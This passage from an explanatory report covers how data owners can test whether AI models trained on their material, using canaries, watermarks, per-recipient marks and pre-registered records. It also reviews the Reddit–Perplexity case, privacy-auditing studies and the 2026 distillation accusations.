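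The test was well designed to show the route the data took. If the access restriction worked, Perplexity can't have found the post on Reddit's own pages or on a site that had copied it. But the test couldn't show who had done the scraping, as Reddit concedes in its own wording. Perplexity made this objection in its motion to dismiss, and also described the text in its product's answer as merely "similar" to the post. The paragraph about the test in Reddit's complaint doesn't give the wording of the post or the number of queries. A random nine-digit number in the post, repeated in the answer, would have ruled out a chance resemblance.

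On 31 July 2026, a federal court in New York let most of the claims about bypassing Google's barriers proceed, according to internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*. At this stage, an American court asks only whether the claims would be plausible if the alleged facts were true. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court based its finding about Perplexity on allegations that the company set the search parameters and ran the queries itself. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the same judge later ruled similarly on Oxylabs, one of the scraping companies.

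The case is therefore not a precedent for using tracers as proof of training. Neither is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the court did not consider such a test.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model learned a number in training should test it with all search tools off. This is easy with an open model, but with a commercial service the auditor may have to trust the provider that search is off. As a control, the auditor can publish a second number on a similar page after the provider has released a version of the model that won't be trained further. That version can't have learned the new number in training, so if the service produces it, the service is getting it from a search.

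### Copies and second-hand training

Even if the model learned the planted number in training, the number may have come from a reposted copy of the article or a data broker's collection. The publisher can look for copies but will find only public ones, and typing the number into a search engine discloses it to someone else.

The developer may also have trained on the outputs of another model that had trained on the articles. Text watermarks and some image marks pass from teacher model to student model this way. Two privacy studies show that specific planted items can leave a trace too. They concern organisations that fine-tune a model on private records and then release text it generates instead of the records.

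In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked what an auditor could learn from the generated text alone. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each of their collections, which held film reviews, news articles or pairs of sentences. They added 12 copies of about half of the canaries to each collection, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on it. The fine-tuned model generated as many records as the original collection held.

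The most successful test used a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it, based on counts of word pairs in the generated text. The auditor calculates the probability this model gives a canary, then divides it by the average result for text from four comparison generators. The best AUCs were 0.74 for film reviews, 0.68 for news and 0.77 for sentence pairs, compared with at least 0.89 for an auditor who could query the fine-tuned model. The 0.77 depended on giving the canaries a category label of their own. The same kind of canary with ordinary labels gave 0.53, close to guessing.

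The canaries hardly ever reappeared word for word. In one experiment with 50-word canaries, an average of 4.9 four-word sequences from a planted canary appeared in the generated text, compared with 4.1 from an unused one. The evidence was a slight change in which words followed which, so a canary needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from the text as from the model.

Strange canaries are the easiest to detect in a model, but they work poorly here because a model asked for film reviews seldom writes anything like them. The AUC for the strangest canaries fell towards 0.5. Meeus and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.76 for film reviews with canaries that began with 30 ordinary words and ended strangely. The strange ending added little, since completely ordinary canaries gave 0.74.

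A generator's developer can also keep a detectable trace from passing through the generator by training it with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model. When Meeus and colleagues did this, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, where 0.5 is random guessing.

In June 2026, researchers at Google found a much more sensitive test. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, train a second language model on the generated text, so that many faint signals add up in its weights:

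1. A language model writes 6,000 fake business emails, with its randomness turned up to make them unusual.
2. The researchers put ten copies of a random half of them into a collection of about 466,000 emails, most of them real ones from the energy company Enron. The copies make up 6.4% of the collection.
3. They fine-tune Gemma 3 12B on the collection and have it generate 100,000 new emails.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original Gemma model on the generated emails.
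5. For each fake email, they measure how much more probable this second model makes it than the original Gemma model does.

With a threshold that flagged 1% of the unused emails, the test detected 32.7% of the planted ones. Counting word pairs detected 1.5%, although Mitchell and colleagues left out the comparison generators that had made the earlier test stronger. (Read literally, their pseudocode adds the planted emails to the second model's training data, which would make the test worthless. The written description mentions only generated emails, so this is probably a slip.)

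With three copies of each email instead of ten, the detection rate fell to 2.4%. That rate is useless for judging a single email, but an owner can pool the results. About 72 of the 3,000 planted emails passed the threshold, compared with 30 of the 3,000 unused ones. Because the researchers chose at random which emails to plant, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 60,000 tries.

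This result is useful to data owners, but it also means that a positive test doesn't show that the developer ever had their documents. The second model was never trained on the Enron collection, yet it tests positive for emails planted there. A competitor's model trained on another model's outputs is in the same position. The experiment did make a positive result more likely, because both models started from the same weights and the second was trained only on generated emails.

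The strength of the trace also doesn't show whether a model trained on the data directly, because many copies that reached it through another model's output can leave a trace like that of a few copies it trained on directly. Planting both random-token and natural-sounding canaries might help. Random tokens were rarely detectable after passing through the generated emails, with a detection rate of 2.4% even at ten copies. Direct training is therefore more likely if a model has strongly memorized an owner's random strings than if it has memorized only the natural-sounding canaries. This idea is untested, and the owner would first have to measure both kinds on their own models, since random tokens were also harder to detect in the model that had trained on them directly.

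Forgery is a further possibility, because anyone who learns a mark can add it to other data.

### A different mark for each recipient

An owner can narrow down the route by giving each recipient a different mark. Suppose the publisher licenses the same 10,000 articles to 20 customers. It draws a random number for each customer and adds it to every article in that customer's copy, and it puts another number on its public website. After a model comes out, the publisher runs the rank test on all 21 numbers. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1%, it counts a number as detected only if its p-value is at most about 0.05%.

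If only customer 7's number passes, the training data probably derives from customer 7's copy. The customer may have sold the copy, had it stolen, or used it to train a model whose outputs the developer then collected. The publisher still has to find out which of these happened, but it can ask one customer for records instead of 20.

Failing to detect a number is weaker evidence than detecting one. If the test detects 60% of the copies that a developer used, it misses the website's number 40% of the time even when the developer copied the whole site. So if the test detects customer 7's number but not the website's, the publisher can say that customer 7's copy was among the sources, but not that it was the only one. A developer with two customers' copies can also compare them, find the numbers and delete them.

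A model provider could try the same thing with watermark keys, but if every account had its own key, each key would mark too few answers. In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, about 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Each key would therefore mark about 0.004% of the collected answers, while the answers-only test by Chang and colleagues could fail even at 10%.

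A provider could instead wait until it finds a group of suspicious accounts, then switch them all to one new key. If a later model carries that key's mark, its training data probably came from those accounts. This would work best if the accounts served only one company. But Anthropic found that one reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, who might post their marked answers on the web.

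### The distillation disputes of 2026

The best-known accusations of 2026 rest on a different kind of evidence. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training:

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers, shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
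| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also matched IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

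None of this evidence is a trace in the accused companies' models. It supports the claims that people at these companies took the answers from Anthropic and knew they were breaking its rules, neither of which a tracer can establish. It is weaker evidence that a particular released model trained on the answers, which a tracer could show. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's reading of its records, because it published totals and descriptions but not the records.

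Earlier accusations had a similar basis. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and that Google had documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April 2026 that the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies was strong.

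In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Their advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic named. It also lists the American models that each company targeted, as Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In the executive summary, the agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also link the campaigns to specific models, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

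The summary mainly describes how the companies got access. They sent requests through cloud providers, services that hide the user's details, and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Like Anthropic's records, this is evidence about the collection of answers. The agencies add that the companies check the answers they collect for defensive countermeasures, so a conspicuous marker might not last long.

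TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's allegations when its article appeared. Months before the advisory, the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind and stressed that Beijing attaches importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

A tracer might not have settled these disputes. If DeepSeek had mixed its 150,000 exchanges into a fine-tuning set of nine million examples, the size one recent open recipe used, they would have made up less than 2% of it. A test on the finished model's answers could easily have missed a watermark at that level. Some of DeepSeek's requests also asked Claude to grade answers, and a grade contains few words to watermark. A mark in the scores, like the one Li and colleagues tested, would suit that case better.

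Still, the two kinds of evidence complement each other. If a provider's records show that a company's staff collected answers under a particular key, and the company's next model carries that key's mark, an innocent explanation is much harder to find.

### What to fix before the test

Much of a tracer's value in a dispute depends on what the owner can prove about the time before the test. The owner should write a record that contains:

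- **The mark.** The planted items or the watermark key, the method of drawing them and the full set of alternatives.
- **The placement.** Where each marked copy went, on what date and who could read it.
- **The test.** The prompts, the score, the treatment of repeated and copied words, and a requirement that search tools are off.
- **The threshold.** The p-value that will count as positive, and the number of marks and models that the owner plans to test.
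- **The controls.** Unused marks for comparison, and the plan for publishing one after the model's release.

The owner can prove the record's age without revealing its contents by computing the file's hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does, and publishing the code or having a third party date it. The owner keeps the file secret until a dispute begins. The file needs a long random string as well as the planted number. Otherwise, someone who knew the rest of the file could find the number within minutes by computing the code for each of the billion possibilities.

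To prove that the number was also drawn at random, the owner can register the hash of a secret string, wait for a public random event such as a lottery, and then hash the secret together with the lottery result to get the number to plant. The owner couldn't have known the result when choosing the secret, and outsiders can't work out the number without the secret.

The third party should also keep a list of every record an owner registers. Otherwise, an owner could register 100 records, test the key in each, and open only the one that gave a good result. If the owner wants to keep using a watermark, the third party could also run the test, so that the accused developer never learns the key.

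The record can't show what the developer knew, so the owner needs separate evidence of notice, such as licence terms or a dated letter. Reddit, for example, sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop using Reddit's content, and alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit posts then increased forty-fold.
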